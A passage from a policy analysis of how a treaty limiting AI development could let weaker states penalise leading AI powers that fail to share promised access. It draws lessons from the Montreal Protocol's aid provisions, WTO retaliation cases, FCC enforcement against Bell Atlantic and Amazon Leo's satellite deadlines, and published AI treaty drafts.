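These countermeasures come closer than the tariff regulation to an automatic restriction on a powerful partner. The United States has no vote on whether they return, and EU customs officers would collect the duties. The countermeasures have never taken effect, because the Commission can postpone them and has preferred to keep the deal. An automatic default prevents the stronger side from blocking a penalty, but the injured side can still call it off under pressure. Excluded states would usually have less leverage than the EU, so they might be even quicker to postpone. They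 could let an outside official decide whether to postpone, though the leading AI states might then pressure that official.

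## Remedies for weaker states in the Montreal Protocol and the WTO

The EU could threaten the United States with tariffs on €93 billion of goods, but few of the states likely to accept limits on their AI development could do anything similar. The Montreal Protocol and the World Trade Organization (WTO), both older systems, give poorer countries some remedy against richer ones. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, shields a developing country that misses its targets because promised aid fell short. The WTO lets any member, however small, retaliate against another that has lost a trade dispute and not complied with the ruling.

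### Aid as a condition of the ozone limits

The ozone bargain resembled the one imagined for AI. Developing countries would give up a useful technology, and richer ones would supply money and substitutes. *The Future of the Montreal Protocol* (Duval, 1999) reports that the treaty's original text mentioned aid only in general terms and created no mechanism to deliver it. Malaysia called the treaty "inequitable", and several developing countries refused to join until there was a way to pay them. They had leverage because growth in their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, could have undone the cuts made elsewhere. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund.

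The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* requires the Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, which are the extra costs a country bears because of the treaty, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Developed countries pay in proportion to their assessed shares of the UN budget. The parties set the Fund's budget by consensus if they can. Otherwise they need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones, so neither group can impose a budget on the other.

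The promise of technology is looser. *Article 10A*, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, requires each party to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best available substitutes reach developing countries quickly and on "fair and most favourable conditions". The article sets no deadline, lists no technologies and does not define what is fair. Private companies owned much of the technology, so governments were promising something they did not fully control. Leading AI states would be in the same position if they promised access to their developers' models.

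### What a developing country can do if the aid falls short

Under paragraph 5 of Article 5, developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations "will depend upon" the effective implementation of the aid provisions in Articles 10 and 10A. Under paragraphs 6 and 7, also in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country may notify the treaty's secretariat at any time that it has taken all practicable steps but cannot meet some or all of its obligations because the aid was inadequate. The secretariat passes the notice to the other parties, who must decide on "appropriate action" at their next meeting. Until then, nobody may start non-compliance procedures against the country.

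Donors cannot block the notice, and the country does not have to prove its case before the protection begins. But the protection is automatic only until the parties' next annual meeting. Extending it requires the same double majority as the Fund's budget, so the donors could refuse. The text does not specify what happens if the meeting reaches no decision, though the protection would probably lapse. Duval makes the protection sound more durable than it is by writing that non-compliance procedures will not apply to a country whose failure results from inadequate aid.

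The notice also leaves the country's targets in place, though it spares the country a penalty for missing them, at least for a while. At most, donors have to discuss the problem at a meeting they would have attended anyway. They do not have to pay more, cut their own chemical use faster or give up any right under the treaty.

No country appears to have sent such a notice, although there is no official statement confirming this. In 1999, Duval considered sending one the developing countries' best option but reported no case of its use.

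Developing countries preferred to complain in public rather than send the notice. Donors had pledged $393 million to the Fund for 1991 to 1994, but by October 1994 only $216 million had arrived, and the Fund had paid out $25 million of that. India threatened to leave the treaty unless developed countries honoured their commitments. In 1996 China estimated that removing CFCs from its refrigerator production would cost $260 million, and said it could not meet its commitments without more money and technology. A country can put pressure on donors with a threat like India's without admitting any failure, but to send the notice it has to declare that it cannot comply. The procedure that the notice protected countries from was also fairly mild. The committee that examined non-compliance could only make recommendations, and the usual response began with help and warnings.

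India's threat also had limits. A party could leave only after four years and with a year's notice, and the remaining parties would then have to stop trading with it in the controlled chemicals and in some goods made with them. This trade ban was the treaty's strongest incentive, but it was aimed at countries outside the treaty. A developing country that left in protest at missing aid would therefore have faced the ban, while the donors that had failed to pay would not.

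### Whether donors owe the money

The United States has argued that contributions to the Fund are not a legal obligation. Largely because of this disagreement, the parties failed in 1992 to agree on a list of situations, including non-payment, that would count as non-compliance. Duval thinks the American position is wrong, and the treaty's wording supports her. Article 10 says that developed countries' contributions "shall" finance the Fund, whereas contributions from others "shall be encouraged". The second phrase would be pointless if both kinds were voluntary.

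According to Duval, donors paid around 88 per cent of what they owed for 1991 to 1995. They wanted the developing countries' cooperation, which probably did more to keep them paying than any clause in the treaty.

The harder question has been how much the Fund needs. A technical panel estimates the cost of compliance before each three-year budget. In July 2026 its estimate for 2027 to 2029 was $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that by November the panel had lowered this to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion. The parties then settled on $695 million, which the Ozone Secretariat described as adequate. Only $360 million of this was new money, and the other $335 million was left over from earlier contributions.

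The parties agreed to a little over half of the panel's lowest figure. The donors had a reasonable case for this, even though it looks like a broken promise. In July they objected that the panel had worked from the maximum amounts that countries could use, not from what they actually used. According to *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, a report by the environmental campaign group EIA, the United States had been saying since 2025 that the previous budget of nearly $1 billion was too high and that the Fund was unlikely to approve projects for much more than half of it. The large sum left over supports this, although slow approval of projects could also leave money unspent, as it had in 1994.

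A developing country that sent the notice in 2027 would have to argue that $695 million was inadequate, even though developing countries had agreed to that figure. The Fund has to cover only the costs that the parties have "agreed", so its obligation falls if they agree to a smaller amount.

### Who has faced a penalty

The treaty does allow a serious penalty, and in November 2025 the parties used it against a developing country. They suspended trade between North Korea and all other parties in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), chemicals that had partly replaced CFCs. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin calls this the first such suspension in the treaty's history. The suspension will last until North Korea complies again, according to the decision published by the Ozone Secretariat.

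The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6* records North Korea's commitment to cut its use of HCFCs from 72.27 tonnes, weighted by ozone damage, to 33.2 tonnes in 2023. By the end of 2025, the Fund had approved about $23.4 million for the country and paid out nearly all of it, according to the Secretariat's figures. It would be unfair to present this as a poor country punished for the donors' failures. But before 2025 the parties had never suspended any party's trade rights, so no donor had lost them over an unpaid contribution.

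A reversed snapback would have added little to the Montreal Protocol, because the treaty bound developed countries first. Developing countries could delay their own cuts for ten years and meanwhile increase their use of the controlled chemicals, up to 0.3 kilograms a person. By the time their limits took effect, they could see whether the richer countries had kept theirs. An AI agreement that restricted the excluded states first would remove this reassurance, giving those states more reason to demand a penalty if they didn't receive what they were promised.

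### How the WTO makes retaliation nearly automatic

The WTO does let a weaker state act against a stronger one. Disputes go to the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit. A panel decides whether a member has broken the trade rules, and a member that loses has a reasonable period to comply. If it doesn't, the winner can ask to suspend some of its own obligations towards the loser, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods.

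The body must grant the request within thirty days of the end of that period unless it decides by consensus to refuse. Under the WTO's dispute rules, a consensus exists only if no member at the meeting formally objects. The state that won the case can object to the refusal of its own request, so a refusal is practically impossible. Some Security Council committees had used this rule, called "negative consensus", for smaller decisions. The reversed vote in Resolution 2231 still depended on a permanent member's veto or a shortage of votes, whereas at the WTO the winning state's objection is enough. Before the WTO replaced the older trade system in 1995, approval required an ordinary consensus, so the losing state could block it.

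Only the permission to raise tariffs is automatic. The winner must impose the tariffs itself, because the WTO does not collect them or fine anyone, and other members do not join in. Higher tariffs also raise prices for the winner's own consumers and factories.

The loser can also challenge the amount of retaliation before an arbitrator, and it must be equivalent to the harm the winner has suffered. Tijmes, in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, finds that WTO rulings treat inducing compliance as the general purpose of retaliation, but give more weight to restoring the balance of trade when they set its level. This seriously limits a small state because it loses little trade in absolute terms and so is allowed only a small retaliation, even if the loss is a large part of its own economy and the same amount is trivial to the state that caused it.

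Cross-retaliation partly addresses this. A state should normally retaliate in the same field as the violation. If that would be impractical or ineffective and the circumstances are serious enough, it can suspend obligations under a different agreement. For example, a country that imports few American goods could stop protecting American copyrights. That would cost its own consumers nothing, at least at first, and would hurt an industry with influence in Washington.

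### Three disputes with much larger economies

Ecuador, Antigua and Barbuda, and Brazil all won the right to cross-retaliate, and none of them ever used it.

| Complaint | Retaliation authorised per year | Used | What the complainant obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador against the EU, over bananas | $201.6 million | No | A settlement in 2001 and lower tariffs from 2009 |
| Antigua against the United States, over online gambling | $21 million | No | No payment or settlement by January 2025 |
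| Brazil against the United States, over cotton subsidies | Set by a formula; $829 million for 2010, by Brazil's calculation | No, but Brazil set a starting date | $147.3 million a year from 2010, then $300 million in 2014 |

Ecuador was the first WTO member allowed to retaliate through services and intellectual property in a dispute over goods. The EU's rules on banana imports favoured former European colonies over Latin American growers, including Ecuador, the world's largest banana exporter. In March 2000 the arbitrators set Ecuador's annual retaliation at $201.6 million, less than half of the $450 million it had requested. They let Ecuador go beyond tariffs because it needed many of the European goods it imported, so they thought tariffs alone might hurt it more than the EU.

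In April 2001 Ecuador and the EU settled. The EU promised to replace its quotas with a simple tariff by 2006, but the tariff it then chose, €176 a tonne, led to more litigation, which the EU lost. It agreed to cut the tariff in stages to €114 only in December 2009. Ecuador's right to retaliate may have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of American pressure. The United States had won its own case against the same rules, and had been collecting punitive tariffs on $191.4 million of European goods a year since 1999.

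Antigua, which had no such ally, complained in 2003 that American laws shut out its online gambling companies, and it won. It claimed losses of $3.4 billion a year, which the US trade representative's office said was more than three times the size of Antigua's economy. The arbitrators assumed that the United States could comply by opening only remote betting on horse races, and in December 2007 they awarded $21 million. But they allowed Antigua to collect it by suspending intellectual property rights.

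Antigua waited until January 2013 to ask for authorisation and had not used it by June 2014, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Bark but no bite* (2014). The government once told the WTO that it would suspend American copyright by the end of the year if the United States did not comply, according to Infojustice. It sought a settlement instead of carrying this out, and has received no payment, according to the Caribbean National Weekly's *Antigua says no settlement in sight for longstanding dispute with the US*. In 2018 its ambassador put the total loss at $315 million, which equals $21 million a year for fifteen years.

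Other governments have tried to shame the United States into paying. Antigua News (2023) reported that St Vincent and the Grenadines, on behalf of African, Caribbean and Pacific states, complained that the largest economy's non-compliance towards one of the smallest members undermined the system. China, India, South Africa and others also urged a settlement. This pressure did not work, although Duval had reported that the threat of exposure worked under the Montreal Protocol because most countries care about their reputations. By January 2025 Antigua's government thought a settlement might take "another generation", according to the Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025).

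In *The Online Gambling Conflict*, Crawford saw the award as a sign of the WTO's authority to address developing countries' concerns, but noted that Antigua had yet to act on it. More than a decade without a payment suggests that this authority can achieve little on its own.

Brazil's case went differently. It had shown that American cotton subsidies depressed world prices, and in August 2009 the arbitrators gave it a formula for calculating its retaliation each year, which came to $829 million for 2010. Brazil planned tariffs on $591 million of goods and could apply the rest to services and intellectual property, because the arbitrators allowed cross-retaliation above a threshold. In March 2010 it published a list of 102 products, including cars and wheat, that would face higher tariffs from 7 April, and began consulting on which intellectual property rights to suspend.

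Before the tariffs began, the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers and to adjust its export credit guarantees. Most of the subsidies continued. The payments stopped in 2013, and the two governments ended the dispute a year later, when the United States agreed to pay a final $300 million and tighten the terms of the guarantees.

Brazil sued to end US cotton subsidies, but the United States in effect paid it to tolerate them. Poorer cotton exporters such as Benin and Mali had brought no case, so they had no award to bargain with. If each excluded state held its own remedy under an access agreement, a leading AI state might likewise buy off the one or two that could hurt it and ignore the rest.

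### Why the right was worth more to Brazil than to Antigua

The WTO's procedure treated Brazil and Antigua alike. Both won their cases and could cross-retaliate, and the United States could not veto either authorisation. But Brazil's award for 2010 was almost forty times Antigua's, and Brazil was a large market for American exporters. The companies on Brazil's retaliation list could see what they would lose and when, so they had reason to press the US government for a settlement.

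Antigua's $21 million a year was too small to worry many American companies. Tariffs would have been useless, because Antigua imports so much of what it consumes from the United States. Suspending copyright was more promising but would have been awkward to carry out, because Antigua would have needed a way to sell or license American works, buyers for them, and a way to value the sales and show it had stayed under the limit. Antigua also depends on American tourists and investors, and could have lost more than the $21 million if the United States had responded by discouraging them.

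Brazil's readiness to act also mattered. It named products and a date within four months of its authorisation, whereas Antigua took five years to ask for authorisation. Antigua might have won something by acting faster and more boldly, but its hesitation was probably a sensible response to its weakness.

The two demands also differed. The United States could satisfy Brazil with money from its farm budget, but to open its gambling market it would have had to change federal and state laws that had strong domestic support. Even a much larger country than Antigua might have struggled to win that change. This difference does not explain why Antigua failed to get a cash settlement, since $21 million a year would have been far less than the United States paid Brazil.

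The automatic default removed the legal obstacle to retaliation but not the economic one. A reversed snapback would do little for a state like Antigua if the severity of the restriction depended on its dollar losses.

### How the system lost its automatic step

Since December 2019 even the legal part has stopped working reliably. A member that loses before a panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven judges and needs three to hear each case. Members appoint the judges by ordinary consensus, so any one country can block an appointment. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers and blocked new appointments until only one judge remained.

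WTO members can still file appeals, although there is nobody to hear them. The Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, and without an adopted ruling the winner cannot request retaliation. The rule of negative consensus is unchanged, but a losing state can appeal to keep a case from reaching the stage where the rule applies. In January 2023 the United States filed such appeals against rulings on its steel and aluminium tariffs.

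Russia and China also hampered the Iran sanctions by keeping posts empty, but only after the sanctions had returned. The WTO's vacancies did more damage because its judges must rule before the automatic step can happen.

In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and other WTO members set up an arbitration arrangement to hear appeals among themselves, as a partial substitute for the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. It does not bind the United States, which has not joined. The EU also changed its own law in 2021 so that it could retaliate when an opponent stalled a case by appealing to the defunct body. That option suits a large economy that can withstand counter-retaliation. A small country with a new complaint against the United States could win before a panel and still not get even the permission to retaliate that Antigua obtained in 2013.

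## Deadlines and access duties for US telephone companies and satellite operators

Antigua won its case against the United States but could not make it comply. A national regulator has more power over a company in its own country, because it can withhold or shrink a licence that the company needs. For example, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and satellite companies, kept the big regional telephone companies out of the long-distance business until they opened their local networks to rivals. Its rules also shrink the licences of satellite operators that launch too slowly.

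### Long-distance service in return for local access

An antitrust settlement in 1982 split the regional "Bell" telephone companies from AT&T and barred them from long-distance service. Section 271 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 set the terms on which they could offer it. A federal appeals court wrote that the section "offers the BOCs [Bell operating companies] a deal" (Williams, in *Sprint Communications Company L.P*). A Bell could immediately sell long-distance service in states where it had no local network, but it needed the FCC's approval for each of its home states.

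*Conditioning the Bells' Entry Into Long Distance* (Schwartz 1999), a speech by a US Justice Department economist, explains the conditions a Bell had to meet before it could enter the long-distance business. The Bell had to complete a 14-point checklist, which included connecting rivals' networks to its own and renting them parts of its network at prices based on cost. It normally needed a binding agreement with at least one operating competitor, and the FCC had to find that it was actually providing every item on the checklist, not just promising to. The FCC also had to consult the state regulator, give "substantial weight" to the Justice Department's view, and decide that approval was in the public interest. The Bell had no deadline for meeting these conditions, but it could not offer long-distance service until it did.

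Critics thought the deal pointless because other parts of the Act already required every local company to cooperate with rivals. In their view, section 271 only delayed competition in long-distance service. More than three years after the Act, no Bell had won approval. Schwartz replied that a regulator cannot easily force a company to build complicated new systems for its rivals, because nobody knows in advance how fast the work can go, and that it is easier if the company wants something in return.

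He insisted on access first for two reasons. Once a Bell had its approval, it would have less reason to cooperate. It would also have more reason to obstruct its rivals, because many customers wanted local and long-distance service from one company. If a Bell could sell both and its rivals could not get local access, it could charge those customers more.

Some evidence supports him. GTE, another large local company, had the same general duty to cooperate but did not need approval to sell long-distance service. In *The Role of Incentives for Opening Monopoly Markets*, Mini (2001) found that the Bells cooperated more with new entrants than GTE did. This is the result one would expect if the reward mattered, though it is not proof, because the companies may have differed in other ways.

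### The lost orders in New York

Bell Atlantic, the local company in New York, applied in September 1999 to sell long-distance service. The state regulator had spent two and a half years on reviews and tests, according to the FCC (1999), and concluded that the company met the checklist. The FCC approved the application on 22 December, and the service began on 5 January 2000.

By then Bell Atlantic's rivals were having serious trouble with their orders. When a rival won a local customer, it sent Bell Atlantic an electronic order. Bell Atlantic was supposed to acknowledge the order, confirm or reject it, and report when the work was done and when its billing records were up to date. If the rival billed the customer before getting that last notice, Bell Atlantic might bill them too. Bell Atlantic was losing some orders and failing to send notices for others.

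The FCC's *Bell Atlantic-New York Authorization Under Section 271 of the Communications Act* (2000) lists complaints from rivals about 33,000 orders in November 1999, 60,000 in December, more than 86,000 in January, and another 48,000 in the first eleven days of February. As the FCC concluded, performance deteriorated after Bell Atlantic entered the long-distance market. But complaints had already nearly doubled while the FCC was considering the application, so the loss of the incentive to cooperate cannot be the whole explanation. Rivals told Channel Futures that the ordering system could not handle large commercial volumes, which would explain why the trouble grew as they won more customers.

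The FCC opened an investigation on 7 February and settled it on 9 March. Bell Atlantic admitted no violation but agreed to pay $3 million to the US Treasury. In a parallel deal with the state regulator, it agreed to give its wholesale customers $10 million in credits. Bell Atlantic (2000) announced both deals on 9 March.

The settlement also turned a general duty into numbers. Every week Bell Atlantic had to report how often it did three things within three business days:

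- resolve a complaint about a missing notice
- confirm or reject an order
- send the billing notice after finishing the work

If the average of the three fell below 90 per cent for two weeks in a row, Bell Atlantic would pay $4 million. A third bad week would cost another $8 million and a fourth another $12 million, for a total of $24 million. Instead of paying, the company could choose to stop advertising long-distance service and signing up new customers for it in New York until it had two good weeks in a row. This option was a kind of suspension, but the company would choose it only if it cost less than paying.

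Bell Atlantic never had to make that choice. It met the required standards in the third to seventh weeks of reporting, according to the FCC's *Bell Atlantic-New York Consent Decree* (2000), and the FCC stopped monitoring it on 20 June. The state regulator had adopted the same standards, and the FCC noted that state orders still required the company to meet them.

### Why the FCC did not suspend the approval

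Whenever a Bell "has ceased to meet any of the conditions required for such approval", section 271(d)(6) allowed the FCC to order the company to fix the problem, fine it, or suspend or revoke its approval. The FCC first had to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, though its *Overview of Enforcement Authority* notes that the hearing could be conducted entirely on paper. The mildest suspension was a "stand-still" order, which would stop a Bell from signing up new long-distance customers but let it keep existing ones.

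The FCC does not appear to have suspended any approval. Its overview of its powers describes the Bell Atlantic settlement but no suspension. It kept granting approvals until December 2003, when it approved the application for Arizona, the latest on its published list. According to the FCC (2004), Verizon, formerly Bell Atlantic, paid $300,000 to settle investigations into its accounting and its treatment of competitors.

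FCC commissioner Gloria Tristani thought the New York settlement was too lenient. She wanted to make Bell Atlantic show why the FCC should not bar it from taking new long-distance customers. She recalled that when the FCC approved the application, it had warned that a systemic problem with a significant number of orders "would warrant a finding of noncompliance". Problems with 86,000 orders in a month appear to have met that test.

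The majority called the settlement "a carefully tailored enforcement response". It gave the FCC weekly data and a schedule of payments within about a month, whereas Bell Atlantic could have contested a suspension in court. The company had also begun installing new software in February, and early reports suggested that it was working. The FCC probably had two other reasons to avoid a suspension, though it did not state them. A suspension would have removed a new competitor from the long-distance market, and the Act was meant to encourage competition. AT&T was also already challenging the December approval in court, so a finding that Bell Atlantic no longer met the conditions would have embarrassed the FCC.

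Service did improve, but the cause may have been a software replacement that Bell Atlantic began before it signed the settlement. The threat of suspension could still have sped up the replacement. In *BOC Busters* (Sunderland, 2002), the consultant Robert Saunders said that financial penalties in New York and Texas had helped to keep access open. Jason Oxman of Covad, a competitor of the Bells, was more doubtful. He wanted "swift and severe consequences" and was waiting to see whether the FCC would follow through.

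The day after the settlement, a New York law firm that bought its local service from AT&T, a competitor of Bell Atlantic, filed an antitrust suit claiming that Bell Atlantic had deliberately mishandled rivals' orders. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), partly because two regulators were already supervising the company and had penalised it. Rivals could still complain to the FCC and seek damages, but the decision left them more dependent on regulators who had chosen the milder penalty.

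### How satellite milestones shrink a constellation

Satellite operators have a simpler duty. Once they get the right to use certain radio frequencies, they must launch the satellites they promised. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps a register of who uses which frequencies. Governments file entries for their operators, and later systems have to work around existing entries. An entry can therefore restrict other operators' satellites even if nobody launches the ones it covers.

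This became a serious problem once operators began planning constellations of hundreds or thousands of satellites. A government had seven years to bring its registered frequencies into use, but it needed only one satellite to do so, according to ITU slides. ITU's *Resolution 35 (WRC-19)* (2019), adopted at that year's World Radiocommunication Conference, added three milestones for constellations in certain frequency bands. An operator must have 10 per cent of its satellites in place two years after the seven-year period ends, 50 per cent after five years and all of them after seven.

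An operator that misses a milestone has to shrink its registered constellation. The new total cannot exceed ten times the number of satellites deployed at the first milestone, twice the number at the second, or the number itself at the third. Suppose that an operator registers 3,000 satellites and keeps falling behind:

| Milestone | Satellites required | Satellites deployed | New maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
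| 10 per cent | 300 | 240 | 2,400 |
| 50 per cent | 1,200 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 100 per cent | 1,800 | 1,700 | 1,700 |

The second requirement is 1,200 satellites because the first cut reduced the constellation to 2,400. By the end, the operator has lost 1,300 registered satellites, none of which it had launched.

The formula reduces the constellation to the largest size for which the operator would have met the milestone. At the first milestone, the operator in the example is 20 per cent short and loses 20 per cent of its constellation. An operator that is one satellite short loses at most ten satellites. This penalty is easier to apply than one that takes away the whole constellation for a narrow miss, because nobody has to decide whether the shortfall justifies such a severe loss.

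The operator's government reports the number of satellites within 30 days of each milestone and submits any cut within 90. If it doesn't report, ITU staff send two reminders and then strike out every satellite missing from its last complete report. The remaining satellites lose their protection against interference from properly registered systems and must not interfere with those systems. Staying silent about a shortfall is therefore worse for the operator than reporting it. Member states do not vote on any of these steps, so the operator's government cannot veto them.

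The resolution allowed operators whose seven-year period ended before 28 November 2022 to request an exemption from the first cut. Their governments had to send detailed information by 1 March 2023, and either the ITU's Radio Regulations Board or the 2023 conference had to approve the request. The exemption covered only the first milestone. In the ITU's *A milestone-based approach for the implementation of frequency assignments* (2023), Canada and the United States proposed deleting it as obsolete.

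The ITU relies heavily on what governments report. It can take away an operator's place in the register, but the power to stop a launch or switch off a satellite belongs to national regulators.

### Amazon's request for more time

The FCC's deadlines are shorter than the ITU's, and its standard penalty is harsher. An operator must deploy half of its satellites within six years of getting its licence and the rest within nine. If it misses the first deadline, it forfeits a bond and its licence automatically shrinks to the satellites already working in orbit. The ITU would let an operator at the 50 per cent milestone keep twice that number.

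Amazon received a licence in July 2020 for a broadband constellation now called Amazon Leo. The full constellation was to have 3,232 satellites, and half of them, 1,616, had to be working by 30 July 2026. On 30 January 2026 Amazon asked for two more years or a waiver. According to the FCC's *Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026), Amazon had launched 180 satellites and expected to have about 700 by the deadline. With 700, it would have lost authorisation for more than 2,500 satellites under the automatic rule. Under the ITU's formula, it would have kept authorisation for 1,400 in total.

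Amazon blamed a shortage of rockets, bad weather, technical problems and the priority given to government launches. It said it had invested more than $10 billion, paid extra to speed up launches and expanded its factory to make 30 satellites a week. Several business groups supported the request.

SpaceX, whose Starlink network would compete with Amazon's, opposed it. SpaceX wanted the late satellites to join a later group of licences, with lower priority in the use of frequencies, but did not ask the FCC to stop Amazon from launching more. It argued that other operators had planned on the FCC enforcing its deadlines, and that letting Amazon exceed the cap would expose them to more interference than they had expected.

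On 5 June the FCC waived the automatic cut. It kept the final deadline of 30 July 2029 and said that Amazon would forfeit its bond if it missed the 2026 deadline. Satellites launched after the 2026 deadline would also temporarily lose their priority. Quartz (2026) explained that Amazon would be responsible for preventing conflicts between those satellites and other networks.

This penalty was much weaker than the original. The satellites would regain their priority once half the constellation was working, or on 30 March 2028 at the latest. Amazon could bring that date forward to 30 October 2027 by certifying that it had built enough satellites to reach the halfway mark and booked their launches. The FCC also excused Amazon from filing a technical study normally required of operators with lower priority, though Amazon still had to coordinate with the other operators or avoid interfering with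 them.

The FCC mainly argued that the cut would have hurt competition by holding back the most advanced challenger to SpaceX, which was the only company selling broadband to American consumers from low orbit. It added that the rule existed to stop companies from hoarding frequencies they did not mean to use, and Amazon was plainly trying to build its network. *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (Stan, 2026) fairly described the decision as both an extension and a loss of priority, since SpaceX got a temporary version of what it had asked for.

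The 2029 deadline may not hold either. Amazon had 331 satellites in orbit when the FCC decided, according to Quartz. That was about 150 more than in January, an increase of roughly 36 a month. To finish on time, Amazon would have to average about 76 a month for three years. It may well speed up as more rockets become available. By early July it had enough satellites for continuous service in some latitudes, according to *Amazon Leo Constellation Ready to Support Initial Service After ULA Mission* (Jewett, 2026). But if it is still well short in 2029, it will have many more customers and an even stronger argument that a cut would harm the public.

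In February 2026, while Amazon's request was pending, the FCC authorised two more Amazon systems, totalling 4,504 satellites. On 18 August, less than three weeks after Amazon missed the deadline, the FCC accepted for review, but did not approve, an application for 5,105 more, according to its *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing Application of Amazon Leo* (2026). The FCC could have made new licences depend on progress with the old one.

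### What gave the regulator its power, and how waivers reduced it

The FCC could restrict these companies because they needed permission that only it could grant. Bell Atlantic could not move its New York network to a country with looser rules, and Amazon could not serve American homes without the FCC's permission to use the frequencies. Neither company had a vote on the penalty. The FCC could simply withhold permission, so it did not need to inflict economic damage from outside, as Antigua would have had to do.

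The duty also had to be measurable. Anyone can count satellites, so Amazon did not dispute that it would miss its deadline. Bell Atlantic's duty to give rivals fair access was much harder to measure until the settlement set a 90 per cent standard. If the FCC had attached that standard and the same payments to its December approval, it could have started collecting the payments in January without an investigation. A promise of access to AI models would need a similarly measurable standard from the start.

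Waivers weakened the satellite deadline even though its penalty was automatic. The FCC may waive any of its rules for "good cause", which requires special circumstances and a benefit to the public. American courts regard this power as part of what allows an agency to apply general rules at all, so removing it entirely would be difficult. The FCC has also used it for smaller operators, giving Space Norway an extra year in 2023 because of the pandemic. It had previously granted Amazon a partial waiver of a rule that tied its licence to a favourable finding from the ITU, according to the FCC's *Request for Modification of the Authorization for the Kuiper NGSO Satellite System* (2024).

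A waiver can be reasonable, such as when a company misses a deadline because its rocket supplier is late and enforcing the deadline would cancel most of a useful network. But the case for a waiver gets stronger as the company becomes more important. The FCC spared Amazon largely because consumers had so few alternatives. A small operator with the same launch delays and no prospect of challenging SpaceX would have had a weaker claim. Other companies can also conclude from the decision that a large investment and a good excuse may be enough to get a waiver. Schwartz had warned about this loss of credibility in the telephone case.

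The ITU's exemption was narrower because the drafters had fixed in advance who could apply, by what date and for which milestone. The FCC's general waiver power has no such limits, and in this case the FCC waived the automatic cut on its own initiative. The bond stayed in place mainly because Amazon had not asked the FCC to waive it and the FCC chose not to waive it unasked.

Section 271 was strongest before approval, when a Bell that failed to open its network could not enter the long-distance market. After approval, the Bell kept its new business unless the FCC acted against it, and the FCC settled for payments. Amazon already had its licence, its factories and hundreds of satellites in orbit when the FCC had to decide whether to enforce the deadline. In both cases, the FCC found it easier to withhold a right than to take it back from a company already using it.

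## How a reversed snapback for AI could be written

If it is easier to withhold a right than to take it back, leading AI developers should not get a permanent exemption from the limits that apply to everyone else. A reversed snapback could instead give them a waiver that lapses if the promised access is not provided. No published treaty proposal appears to do this, but several contain parts a drafter could use.

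### What existing proposals provide

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers such AI likely to cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations (individual calculations by chips), slightly fewer than many leading models of 2025 used. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

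Under the draft's dispute procedure, an accused state would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this did not settle the matter, an Executive Council could order more monitoring or new restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "Protective Actions", which might include military strikes. But the Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and it could act only by consensus. Any remedy for a third country's complaint against the United States would therefore need American consent, which makes it hard to see the Council as the "neutral arbitrator" that MIRI's *Summary* of the draft suggests it might be.

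The draft also does not appear to require any party to share AI by a set date. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as a possible reward for joining, but under the draft's article on testing models, parties do not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A country that joined hoping to use American models could not claim a broken promise if it never got access.

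A companion draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the same danger. The treaty's council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones. Each has one vote, and none has a veto. The largest training runs stay banned unless the council exempts them from the training cap, which takes a two-thirds majority, or ten votes if every member takes part. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations may go ahead by default if the treaty's agency does not respond within thirty days, although the agency can extend that deadline.

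These drafts put most of their economic pressure on states that do not join. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that only parties could buy AI chips, which would give countries a reason to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes another plan in which an international organisation would certify states that met its standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The review also discusses sharing AI resources to attract states that are behind, but does not link a failure to share with limits on the leading developers.

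*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a cap on training that would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

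An expiring cap would weaken a reversed snapback, because losing a waiver has no effect once the cap ends. A leading AI state that missed a deadline in the fifth year could wait for the cap to expire. The treaty should keep the cap in force as long as any waiver remains lapsed, much as the Iranian snapback cancelled Resolution 2231's expiry date.

A short notice period would create a similar escape. Finke's terms require four months' notice, so a state that expected to miss a deadline of 1 January 2030 could announce its withdrawal on 1 September 2029 and be out by the deadline. Under a twelve-month rule, it would have to decide by 1 January 2029, when it might still expect to meet the deadline. Finke chose a short period so that parties could react if an outsider began to catch up. The treaty could keep four months for that situation and require twelve for any other.

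### Offers of access in 2026

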